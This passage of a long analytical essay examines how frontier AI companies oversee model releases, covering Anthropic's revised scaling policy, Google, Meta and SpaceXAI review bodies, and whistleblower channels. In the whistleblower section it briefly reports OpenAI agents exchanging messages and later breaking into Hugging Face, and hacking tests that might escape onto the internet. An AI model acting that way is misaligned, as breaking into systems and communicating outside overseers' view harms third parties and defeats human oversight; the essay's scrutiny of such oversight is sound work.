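A critic can accept that a long pause by one company might backfire and still think Anthropic gave up too much. The old promise would often have required only a delay until a particular safeguard was ready. OpenAI slowed Astra for several weeks in 2026, then shelved its successor, and remained one of the leading developers. Anthropic's argument is much weaker against a delay of several weeks than against a pause of a year.

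Every developer can also make the same argument. If each continues because the others will, nobody stops, even if they would all prefer to. The two remaining promises are meant to help with this, but both depend on strong evidence about competitors, who keep their models and safeguards secret. Neither promise applies in the most likely case, where several companies are about equally advanced and none knows much about the others' precautions.

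Anthropic judges the argument and also has a great deal of money at stake. When it went public, it had about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within twelve months. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The policy treats dramatic success at using AI to improve AI as a danger threshold.

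Anthropic replaced an unconditional commitment with one that will rarely apply. The best defense of this change is that a promise the company would break under pressure protects nobody, and that it is more honest to admit this beforehand. That defense has some merit, but Anthropic could have kept a smaller promise, such as a fixed maximum delay while it finishes a missing safeguard, and asked the trust to approve any exception.

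### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The new policy's first serious test came on 10 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company stated in an amended filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall pace and its expectations of future models, not on the performance of current ones.

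The threshold can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is an observed or expected doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automation is plausibly a large part of the reason and the doubling seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of ordinary progress in one year. If more computing power and better methods normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, a doubled pace would make it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective in a year.

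The day before, Anthropic had published a different assessment in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November. It wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are consistent, because the first was about a single model and the second was about where the company's research was heading. But Anthropic made the second, more important statement in a document for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. A company can be sued over misleading statements in a prospectus, while the RSP is voluntary. Securities law may therefore have done more than the safety policy to make Anthropic disclose the finding when it did.

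#### What the finding triggers

Meeting the threshold does not stop any training or release. It brings into play the measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers, which it had launched by April
- record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models
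- examine Claude's tendencies systematically, partly by studying its internal workings
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its established bug-bounty programmes combined
- publish its progress on these in risk reports, with at least one disinterested outside reviewer

The recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. Under them, a developer at this stage should be able to make a strong argument that no malicious insider with full access, not even the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has not promised to meet that standard on its own. By contrast, the policy in force until February required stronger safeguards once a model reached one of the thresholds for automated AI research, and the company had committed not to train or deploy the model without them.

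It is less clear whether the finding triggers the two promises to delay, or the rule that a heavily redacted risk report must go to an outside reviewer. All three refer to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross this threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met but maintains that its newest released model does not meet it. The promise about having a lead also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it may already apply, but only if the company has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The RSO makes judgement calls like these.

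In one respect Anthropic acted earlier than it had to, by declaring the threshold met on the basis of a forecast. Benchmark results lag behind the research that produces them, so a company that waited for proof of faster progress would find out too late. In the previous version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had recognized one significant acceleration only after it happened. NASA's booster managers did the opposite with the O-rings. However, outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast. The company has not stated which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and METR, an outside evaluator with access to company data, could not publish the forecasts it saw. The next risk report, due by February 2027, will show what Anthropic has done in response.

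### What the trust could do in a dispute

The trustees are more independent than any other overseers of an AI company described so far. They have no financial interest in Anthropic, and neither the founders nor the investors appoint them. The RSO is much less independent if, as in the past, a co-founder holds the post. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the directors whom the trust elects must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This duty is looser than that of OpenAI's directors, who must leave shareholders' interests out of safety decisions.

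If the trustees thought a model too dangerous to release, they would have few moderate options. They could order an outside review, which would take weeks, or refuse to approve a risk report if the marginal-risk rule applied. They could also ask the directors they had elected to stop the release, and replace any who refused. Those directors could dismiss the chief executive, but that went badly when OpenAI's board tried it. A power to delay one release for a month would be less drastic and much easier to use.

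On paper, the trustees receive the full risk report, the internal criticism and regular briefings. At least 200 employees read the same unredacted report and could warn the trustees if something were missing. But briefings can cover only what the company knows, and the company's understanding of its own work may be getting worse. Anthropic warned investors that as AI does more of the research, the company "may lose visibility" into processes that people then struggle to understand or control.

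The trust's right to elect directors is its most durable power, because it is in the company's charter and removing it apparently requires the founders and employees to act together. The trust's power to approve certain risk reports and its say over outside reviewers exist only in the RSP. A majority of the board can remove these powers after consulting the trust, and California can't enforce them as it can enforce its agreement with OpenAI.

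## Google, Meta and SpaceXAI: review bodies under founder control

At Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the people who review a model's safety answer to executives. None of the three has anything like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's committee of outside directors. Founders hold the decisive votes in each parent company: Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet (which owns Google), Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Elon Musk at SpaceX (which bought xAI in February 2026). Anthropic's founders also have a powerful vote, but the trust elects most of the company's directors.

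A founder with that much power could protect a cautious decision, since impatient investors can't vote him out. But these founders also help build the products. Zuckerberg and Musk run their companies, and Brin came out of retirement to work on Google's AI. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an engineer who described him as "incredibly hands-on".

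### The ethics board nobody saw

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, and agreed as part of the deal to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology. *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (Hurn, 2017) reports that the public learned of this agreement only through a leak. Two years after the sale, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the board had convened. A year later, the company still refused to say who the members were or what they discussed.

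DeepMind's board may have done useful work in private. INPO also keeps its findings secret, but it shares them with the utilities' insurer, whereas DeepMind's board is not known to have reported to anyone outside the company. The public also could not enforce a promise between Google and DeepMind, and Google owned DeepMind after the sale.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). They reportedly argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Google ended the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted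 by Fudzilla (2021).

Google's position is understandable, because few companies would buy a research lab and then give up control of it. DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they sold. OpenAI and Anthropic set up their unusual structures while their founders could still choose the legal form.

### A council that lasted nine days

On 26 March 2019 Google also announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise on matters such as face recognition and biased algorithms. The council was to meet four times that year, according to *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019). Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reported that within a week one person had declined to join and Google staff had petitioned against another. Google ended the council on 4 April, explaining in a note added to its launch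 announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment".

This is poor evidence that Google silences its critics, because the council had not yet given any advice and Google dissolved it in response to protests from employees and outside groups. However, Google could have replaced one or two members, as NASA has done with its safety panel, instead of dropping the whole council. That month it also disbanded an outside panel that had reviewed DeepMind's healthcare work since 2016, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

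Google promised in 2019 to find other ways of getting outside opinions. It now has outsiders test some models, but it has not announced another outside council to oversee its AI work.

### Google's present councils

Google has described four bodies that review or advise on its AI. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* (as of March 2026) covers the first two, and Google's *Progress Report* (2026) covers the other two. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can.

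| Body | Who leads it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility | Evaluates projects against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and its chief AGI scientist | Works with the first council on extreme risks from future systems |
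| Launch Review forum | Not published | Approves model releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Not published, but its members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board | Makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities |

The two safety councils have named leaders, but Google has not disclosed that either has a veto. Google has not published a chair, membership list or voting rule for the forum that approves releases. Alphabet's directors take part only in the AGI Futures Council, which does not decide on releases.

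Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, mentions none of these bodies. It sets danger thresholds for help with weapons, hacking, manipulating people and speeding up AI research. A release then goes through these steps:

1. Staff test a new model against the thresholds before its first release outside Google. They can skip this for small, private releases that Google judges low-risk.
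2. If the model has reached a threshold, they add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. For the higher thresholds they must also write a "safety case", an argument that the risk is acceptable.
3. "The appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The release goes ahead only if it is.

Google also applies the third step to risky uses of such models inside the company, such as automating AI research. That is an advantage over a committee that meets only before public launches. But the framework does not identify the governance function. It is probably the Launch Review forum, which Google reports approves releases. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research group GovAI, criticises Google for not stating who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. But the post judges the new version an improvement,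 partly because it added lower thresholds that trigger checks earlier. It also tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep one framework rather than write a separate one for regulators as OpenAI did.

Whoever decides may also use the marginal-risk argument if a competitor's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. Unlike Anthropic, Google requires no extra approval for this.

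### Delays, lapses and a changed standard

There is no public record of either safety council refusing or delaying a model. Google did delay Gemini 3.5 Pro repeatedly in the summer of 2026, but it did so because the model had missed internal performance goals, according to PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026).

The clearest case of restraint came on 30 September 2026, when Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public. It gave access only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to keep the model away from hackers, and offered the US government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google did this even though it had spent much of the year behind its competitors and needed a strong product. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs DeepMind day to day, announced the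 decision. As with OpenAI's shelved model, outsiders can't tell whether a review body forced the decision, supported it or was only told about it.

In its best-known lapse, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a model card, the document that summarises a model's testing and limits. Google answered that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety. But people could already use the model, so they needed the information even if the release was experimental. The delay caused no known harm, and the testing may have been thorough. The current framework requires testing before a new model's first wide release but sets no deadline for publishing the results.

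Google's executives can also change the standard that the Responsibility and Safety Council applies. The council judges projects against the AI Principles, and in February 2025 Google removed the principles' 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider, Nolan reports. Google has not disclosed whether the council reviewed the contract. If the council did, it could no longer cite the 2018 pledge, which would have been its clearest ground for objecting.

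DeepMind has since moved closer to Google's management. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman, and nobody replaced him. Kavukcuoglu took over operations and reports directly to Pichai. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he assured staff that DeepMind's mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, and called for "absolute intention and velocity".

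Engineers told Nolan that DeepMind was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Both statements could be true of research, but for safety reviews, the change removed a chief executive who might have sided with the councils against Google.

### Who signs off at Meta and SpaceXAI

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in its present form since April 2026, is much more specific than Google's framework about who decides. The framework SpaceXAI has used since 30 June (xAI, 2026) is less specific than either.

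| | Meta | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release | The chief AI officer | Not published |
| Who can overrule that person | Not published | Not published |
| Part played by directors | General oversight of product and regulatory compliance, with no stated role in releases | None stated |
| Part played by outsiders | Experts may help to identify threats and test models, but do not vote | Experts may supply information, but have no stated role in the decision |

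Meta's chief AI officer works with a Director of Alignment and Risk, who manages the risk assessments. Together they decide how dangerous a model is before safeguards are applied. One passage of the framework lets either of them approve a deployment, while another requires the chief AI officer's approval. This inconsistency matters little in practice, because the director reports to the chief AI officer. Meta promises the director enough staff, money and computing power for the job. But the director has no stated way to take the matter to the board if the chief AI officer wants to release a model the director considers unsafe.

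Meta launched Muse Spark, its first model under the new framework, on 8 April 2026 and said it had evaluated the model extensively beforehand, according to Fortune (2026). Meta (2026) presented a safety report on the model the same day as part of its new approach, but the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 28 April. Meta either published the full report nearly three weeks after the launch or revised it by then. The framework would allow a short delay, since it requires publication only "in a timely manner".

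SpaceXAI promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, but doesn't say who decides. The governance section of its policy is two sentences long. The previous version, xAI (2025), set two numerical limits. A model could answer no more than about one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and its rate of lying on a test of honesty under pressure had to be below 50%. The second limit was very lax, but an outsider could have checked a model against it. SpaceXAI dropped both limits six months later, along with a promise that staff could report breaches anonymously.

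SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 without a model card on 9 July 2026, nine days after the new framework took effect, according to *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026). This doesn't seem to have broken the framework, which commits the company to document its risk assessments but not to publish them.

### Can lawyers and auditors do the job?

A large listed company already has lawyers, compliance staff, internal auditors and directors who examine its accounts. It also has a lot to lose in court. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist whom Google had picked for its 2019 council, said in KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that companies such as Google and Microsoft worry about liability, so they want to show that they tried their best to build a product properly before releasing it.

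This argument has some merit. Stock exchange rules require an audit committee, so Alphabet can't dissolve its own in nine days. Meta now uses a "Lines of Defense" model, similar to the one Schuett found missing from big technology companies in 2022. When SpaceX prepared to sell shares, it had to tell investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes could bring regulatory trouble. It had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, partly over sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Lists Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as Regulatory Risk in IPO Filing*.

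But they did so after people had complained about the images. Financial and legal controls work well for harms that have already led to lawsuits, but much less well for deciding whether to release a model whose first serious accident could be a catastrophe that no litigation reserve would cover.

Compliance staff also need a rule to enforce. They can confirm that someone at Google judged a risk "acceptable", but the framework gives them little basis for disputing that judgement. Boeing had all these functions and a regulator when its employees found no requirement that the 737 MAX's MCAS software violated.

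Management can also weaken these functions without abolishing them. *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025) reported that Meta planned to have AI take over reviews of privacy and societal risks. AI may well handle routine reviews faster and more consistently than people, but it is less clear that it would challenge a senior executive over an unusual one. On balance, ordinary corporate controls are a useful addition to a safety body with its own authority, but they are a poor replacement for it.

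### Four questions, three companies

None of the three companies has a review body that is independent of management. Meta's risk director works for the person who approves releases, executives lead Google's safety councils, and SpaceXAI has not identified any reviewers.

Under the companies' written rules, Google's unnamed governance function and Meta's chief AI officer can each refuse a release. Neither company has published a rule that bars its chief executive from overruling a refusal. Meta's chief executive also controls the shareholder vote, so the directors could not resist him for long.

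These bodies should do best on access to information, because their members work alongside the people who build the models and can question them every day, which OpenAI's part-time committee can't do. Meta also promises its internal governance staff sufficient access to check product teams. But insiders may come to share the project's assumptions, as NASA's technical authorities probably did with Starliner's thrusters, and these bodies have no outside members to question those assumptions.

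These review bodies have very little staying power, because the companies can rewrite their sign-off rules without the consent of a trust or an attorney general. California's AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so outsiders can at least notice when one changes. The founders could also use their control to strengthen the rules. Zuckerberg, for example, could let Meta's risk director appeal to the board's independent directors, and no other shareholder could stop him.

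## Whistleblower channels at AI companies

An oversight body can act only on the dangers it hears about, and the people who first notice a danger often have no seat on any committee. OpenAI's staff, for instance, saw its agents exchanging messages two months before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A whistleblower channel lets an employee report a problem without relying on a manager to pass it on. To be useful, it has to:

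- accept the report, even if the employee can't name a broken rule
- protect the employee from punishment
- deliver the report to someone who can act on it and is not its subject
- offer a way outside if the company does nothing

### What happened to Roger Boisjoly

Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who fought hardest against Challenger's launch, had no such channel. On 31 July 1985 he wrote to Robert Lund, the head of engineering, that a failure of the O-rings could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a team to fix the seals but gave it so little support that one member began a memo that October with the word "HELP!" Lund had the power to act on Boisjoly's warning, but on the night before the launch he reversed the engineers' advice, and Boisjoly had no recognised way to appeal to anyone above him.

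After the accident, Boisjoly gave his memos to the Presidential Commission and contradicted his managers in testimony. Thiokol kept him on the payroll but cut him off from NASA and the redesign of the joint. The commission's chairman rebuked the company for how it treated the engineers who had spoken up. Under pressure from Congress, Thiokol put one of them, Allan McDonald, in charge of the redesign. Boisjoly went on sick leave in July 1986 and never returned. A court dismissed his lawsuits against the company.

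A rule against firing whistleblowers would have given the Thiokol engineer little protection, because the company never fired him. A company can end an engineer's useful career by leaving him out of meetings.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

American aviation protects people who report safety problems by sending their reports to an organisation with no power over them. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had nearly done the same six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The FAA started a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA ever since.

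A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes what happened and gives their name on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter for details.
3. They remove anything that could identify the reporter and send back the strip, which serves as proof of the report.
4. They add the anonymised report to a public database and alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards.

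If the FAA learns of an accidental violation in some other way, it won't fine the reporter or suspend their licence, as long as they reported it within ten days and the FAA hasn't found them in violation in the previous five years. This immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. People have filed more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

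The immunity gives pilots a selfish reason to report, which is probably more reliable than courage. However, NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard. The system also works best for honest mistakes, since pilots gain little from immunity for their own errors when they want to accuse an airline's managers.

AI developers have no scheme comparable to NASA's. The closest may be Third Opinion, a service run by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). It lets AI insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The service helps one worried person at a time, but unlike NASA's alerts, it doesn't warn the rest of the industry.

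### Do companies with more internal reports do better?

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than 1.2 million reports by employees of American public companies, using data from NAVEX, which sells reporting hotlines. Companies whose employees used the hotline more had fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them, which suggests that a large number of internal complaints need not be a bad sign. Each increase in use of one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ, was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 per cent lower total settlements over three years.

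The link between more hotline reports and less legal trouble is only a correlation. A company whose managers listen may receive more reports and also treat its staff and customers better, in which case the hotline itself would explain little of the difference. The study also measured legal trouble rather than accidents, and many hotline complaints concern everyday matters such as harassment or theft, so the study doesn't show whether a hotline would help prevent a rare technical disaster. It does suggest that a company should worry if its channel receives hardly any reports.

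### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*). Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After the press coverage, OpenAI backed down and said it would release past employees from the agreements.

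In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. AI News lists what they asked companies to do:

- not enforce non-disparagement clauses or retaliate against people who raise concerns about risk
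- provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts
- let employees share such concerns publicly, with suitable protection for trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, credited OpenAI for changing the agreements. But he warned that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", as quoted in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*.

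Anthropic now promises in its safety framework that no non-disparagement clause will stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. The request about confidential information has made much less progress. OpenAI (2026), citing national security, still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. This caution is reasonable, because details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, but the public can't check an employee's warning if the employee can't reveal the evidence for it.

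In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Even if the allegations were true, the dismissals may make other staff more cautious about discussing safety problems with outsiders.

### What OpenAI does with a safety concern

OpenAI published its internal reporting policy in October 2024, before any other frontier developer, and expanded it from three pages to 13 in January 2026. The new version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), covers contractors and interns as well as employees. Its definition of retaliation includes isolating someone, as Thiokol did to Boisjoly. Staff can report concerns through an anonymous hotline, which also lets the compliance team ask them questions without learning who they are.

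OpenAI's policy separates misconduct, which means breaking a law or a company policy, from AI safety concerns. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, so an employee can raise one without identifying a broken rule. Boeing's staff dropped a question about the MCAS software because they found no violation. Under OpenAI's policy, an employee could report a similar question as a safety concern.

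OpenAI handles misconduct reports differently from other reports. It aims to acknowledge them within two business days, investigate, and update the person who made the report within 30 days. After some types of case, it may check for signs of retaliation 30 to 45 days later.

OpenAI says its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for the review. The compliance team and technical experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, they can let the decision stand. If not, they can take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

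This makes some sense, because a hotline can't reopen every technical argument an employee loses. But the review tests how OpenAI made a decision, not whether the decision is safe. The advice of Thiokol's managers to launch Challenger could have passed such a review, because they were the right people to advise NASA about the boosters and had heard all the engineers' arguments.

AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer and found that it at least partly addressed 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. AIWI also noted that the policy has no appeals process, no direct route to the SSC for people who disagree with the outcome of their report, and no commitment to give the board regular figures. It found the policy unclear on how independent the compliance team is of executives.

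The most important gap is that OpenAI staff have no direct route to the SSC. OpenAI's compliance team and its experts decide whether a concern goes any higher, whereas a NASA engineer can appeal a formal dissent level by level up to the administrator. The committee could fix this itself by giving staff an inbox that only its members can read.

### Anthropic's narrower channel

Anthropic's published policy, from December 2025, covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, as AIWI points out in a separate analysis, and Anthropic had not published the policies that cover other misconduct. Outside research partners also seem able to use the channel. NAVEX, the company that supplied Stubben and Welch's data, handles the anonymous reports.

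The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises staff a choice of recipients for their reports, including the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who also approves models, and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Version 2.2 mentioned only the RSO as the recipient of ordinary reports.

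Anthropic commits to investigating each report promptly and documenting what it finds. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company has followed the RSP's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

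The quarterly update is an advantage over OpenAI's written policy. Directors who see every report can notice a pattern that managers have dismissed case by case, and they can ask why a quarter passed without any reports. The RSP doesn't require Anthropic to send the update to the trustees who elect most of those directors, though it easily could.

The main weakness is that the channel covers only breaches of the policy. Since February 2026 the RSP has contained fewer firm promises and more goals, so there is less to violate. An employee who believes a model is too dangerous has no noncompliance to report if everyone followed the procedure. A second executive can receive the report, but the RSO interprets the policy, so that executive may have to disagree with the RSO, a co-founder, about the company's rules.

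Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) had published no whistleblowing policy when AIWI checked in January 2026. They may well have good internal hotlines, but outsiders, including job applicants, cannot compare them. Drew suggested in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI's update could pressure other companies to follow. SpaceXAI, by contrast, dropped its promise of anonymous reporting.

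### What the law protects

A company can rewrite its whistleblower policy, and its promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court. American law has mostly protected people who report particular kinds of illegal conduct. California and the European Union have extended protection to some AI workers, and Congress is considering a broader law.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
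|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026 | A bill, not yet law in August 2026 |
| People protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and others | Employees, with contractors added in one version |
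| Reports protected | Serious dangers from a catastrophic risk, or breaches of the act | Breaches of EU law | "Substantial and specific" dangers to public health, safety or national security, and breaches of law |
| Where they can report | Managers, internal investigators, the state attorney general or federal authorities | The company, a public authority and, in limited cases, the public | Inside the company or to the government |

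SB 53 also requires large developers to run a channel for anonymous reports. They must give anyone who files a report monthly updates, tell officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter, and remind employees of their rights every year. AIWI found no explicit commitment to several of these duties in OpenAI's policy, though the company may carry them out in practice.

Critics object that SB 53 protects too few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A safety tester is probably covered, but an engineer who discovers the same danger while training models may not be. OpenAI's policy doesn't restrict who can use its anonymous line, so its staff can report without first working out whether they qualify for legal protection.

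SB 53 also sets a high threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than that, and Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had warned a government agency that the company's hacking tests might escape onto the internet.

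Koch and two co-authors prefer the federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, because courts have not required a "substantial and specific" danger to be a catastrophe. The bill would also bar companies from making employees agree in advance to settle whistleblower disputes in private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Koch also leads AIWI, so the article is advocacy, but it is right that the bill would fill a gap.

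European law protects more kinds of people, though they still need to report a breach. Ignoring a serious danger could count as one, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The directive also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, for instance if the authorities did not act in time or the danger is imminent. It is less clear how much these protections help a researcher in San Francisco with an American contract.

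Lawyers often advise against using internal channels first. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues finding that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't prove that reporting internally is more dangerous, because if most people tell their employer first, they will make up most of the cases even if going outside carries the same risk. But reporting only internally does have a legal disadvantage. In *Digital Realty* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects only whistleblowers who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

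### Cases in 2026

There is no public record of anyone using SB 53's whistleblower protections in the law's first year. Confidential reports may exist, and the state attorney general must start publishing anonymised summaries of them in 2027.

The clearest related case relies on older California law. On 9 June 2026 Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer, sued the company and SpaceX for retaliation and wrongful discharge, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim alleges that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, rejected his requests for safety mechanisms even though Elon Musk expected proper testing. He says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to brief the company's leaders on AI safety. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and no court has decided whether his account is true.

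SB 53 was not yet in force when Kim lost his job. His lawyers argue that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. They probably chose this wording because the older law protects warnings about danger only if they also report illegal conduct.

Retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 makes retaliation somewhat easier for covered employees to prove. Once they show that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company needs clear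 and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### Leaving instead of reporting

The warnings that attracted the most attention in 2026 came from people who resigned. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he left two months before his equity would have vested.

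Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such powerful AI.

Anthropic's leaders largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that the company was trying its best but did not "yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building.

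No reporting channel could have settled this disagreement, because channels help when the people in charge don't know something, and Anthropic's leaders already knew about the danger Coxon described. His resignation had more effect on politicians. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) relays a report that the resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan AI safety bill under negotiation in the Senate.

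David Robinson resigned from OpenAI soon afterwards. He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he called the company's culture "broken" and argued that moving quickly from launch to launch left too little room for care. He wrote that OpenAI's practice of fixing problems as they appear, which it calls iterative deployment, "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He called for the level of rigour found at nuclear plants.

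OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That may be true, but it doesn't address Robinson's point that failures may become too large to recover from. Trial and error is a good way to improve a product as long as each failure is small enough to recover from.

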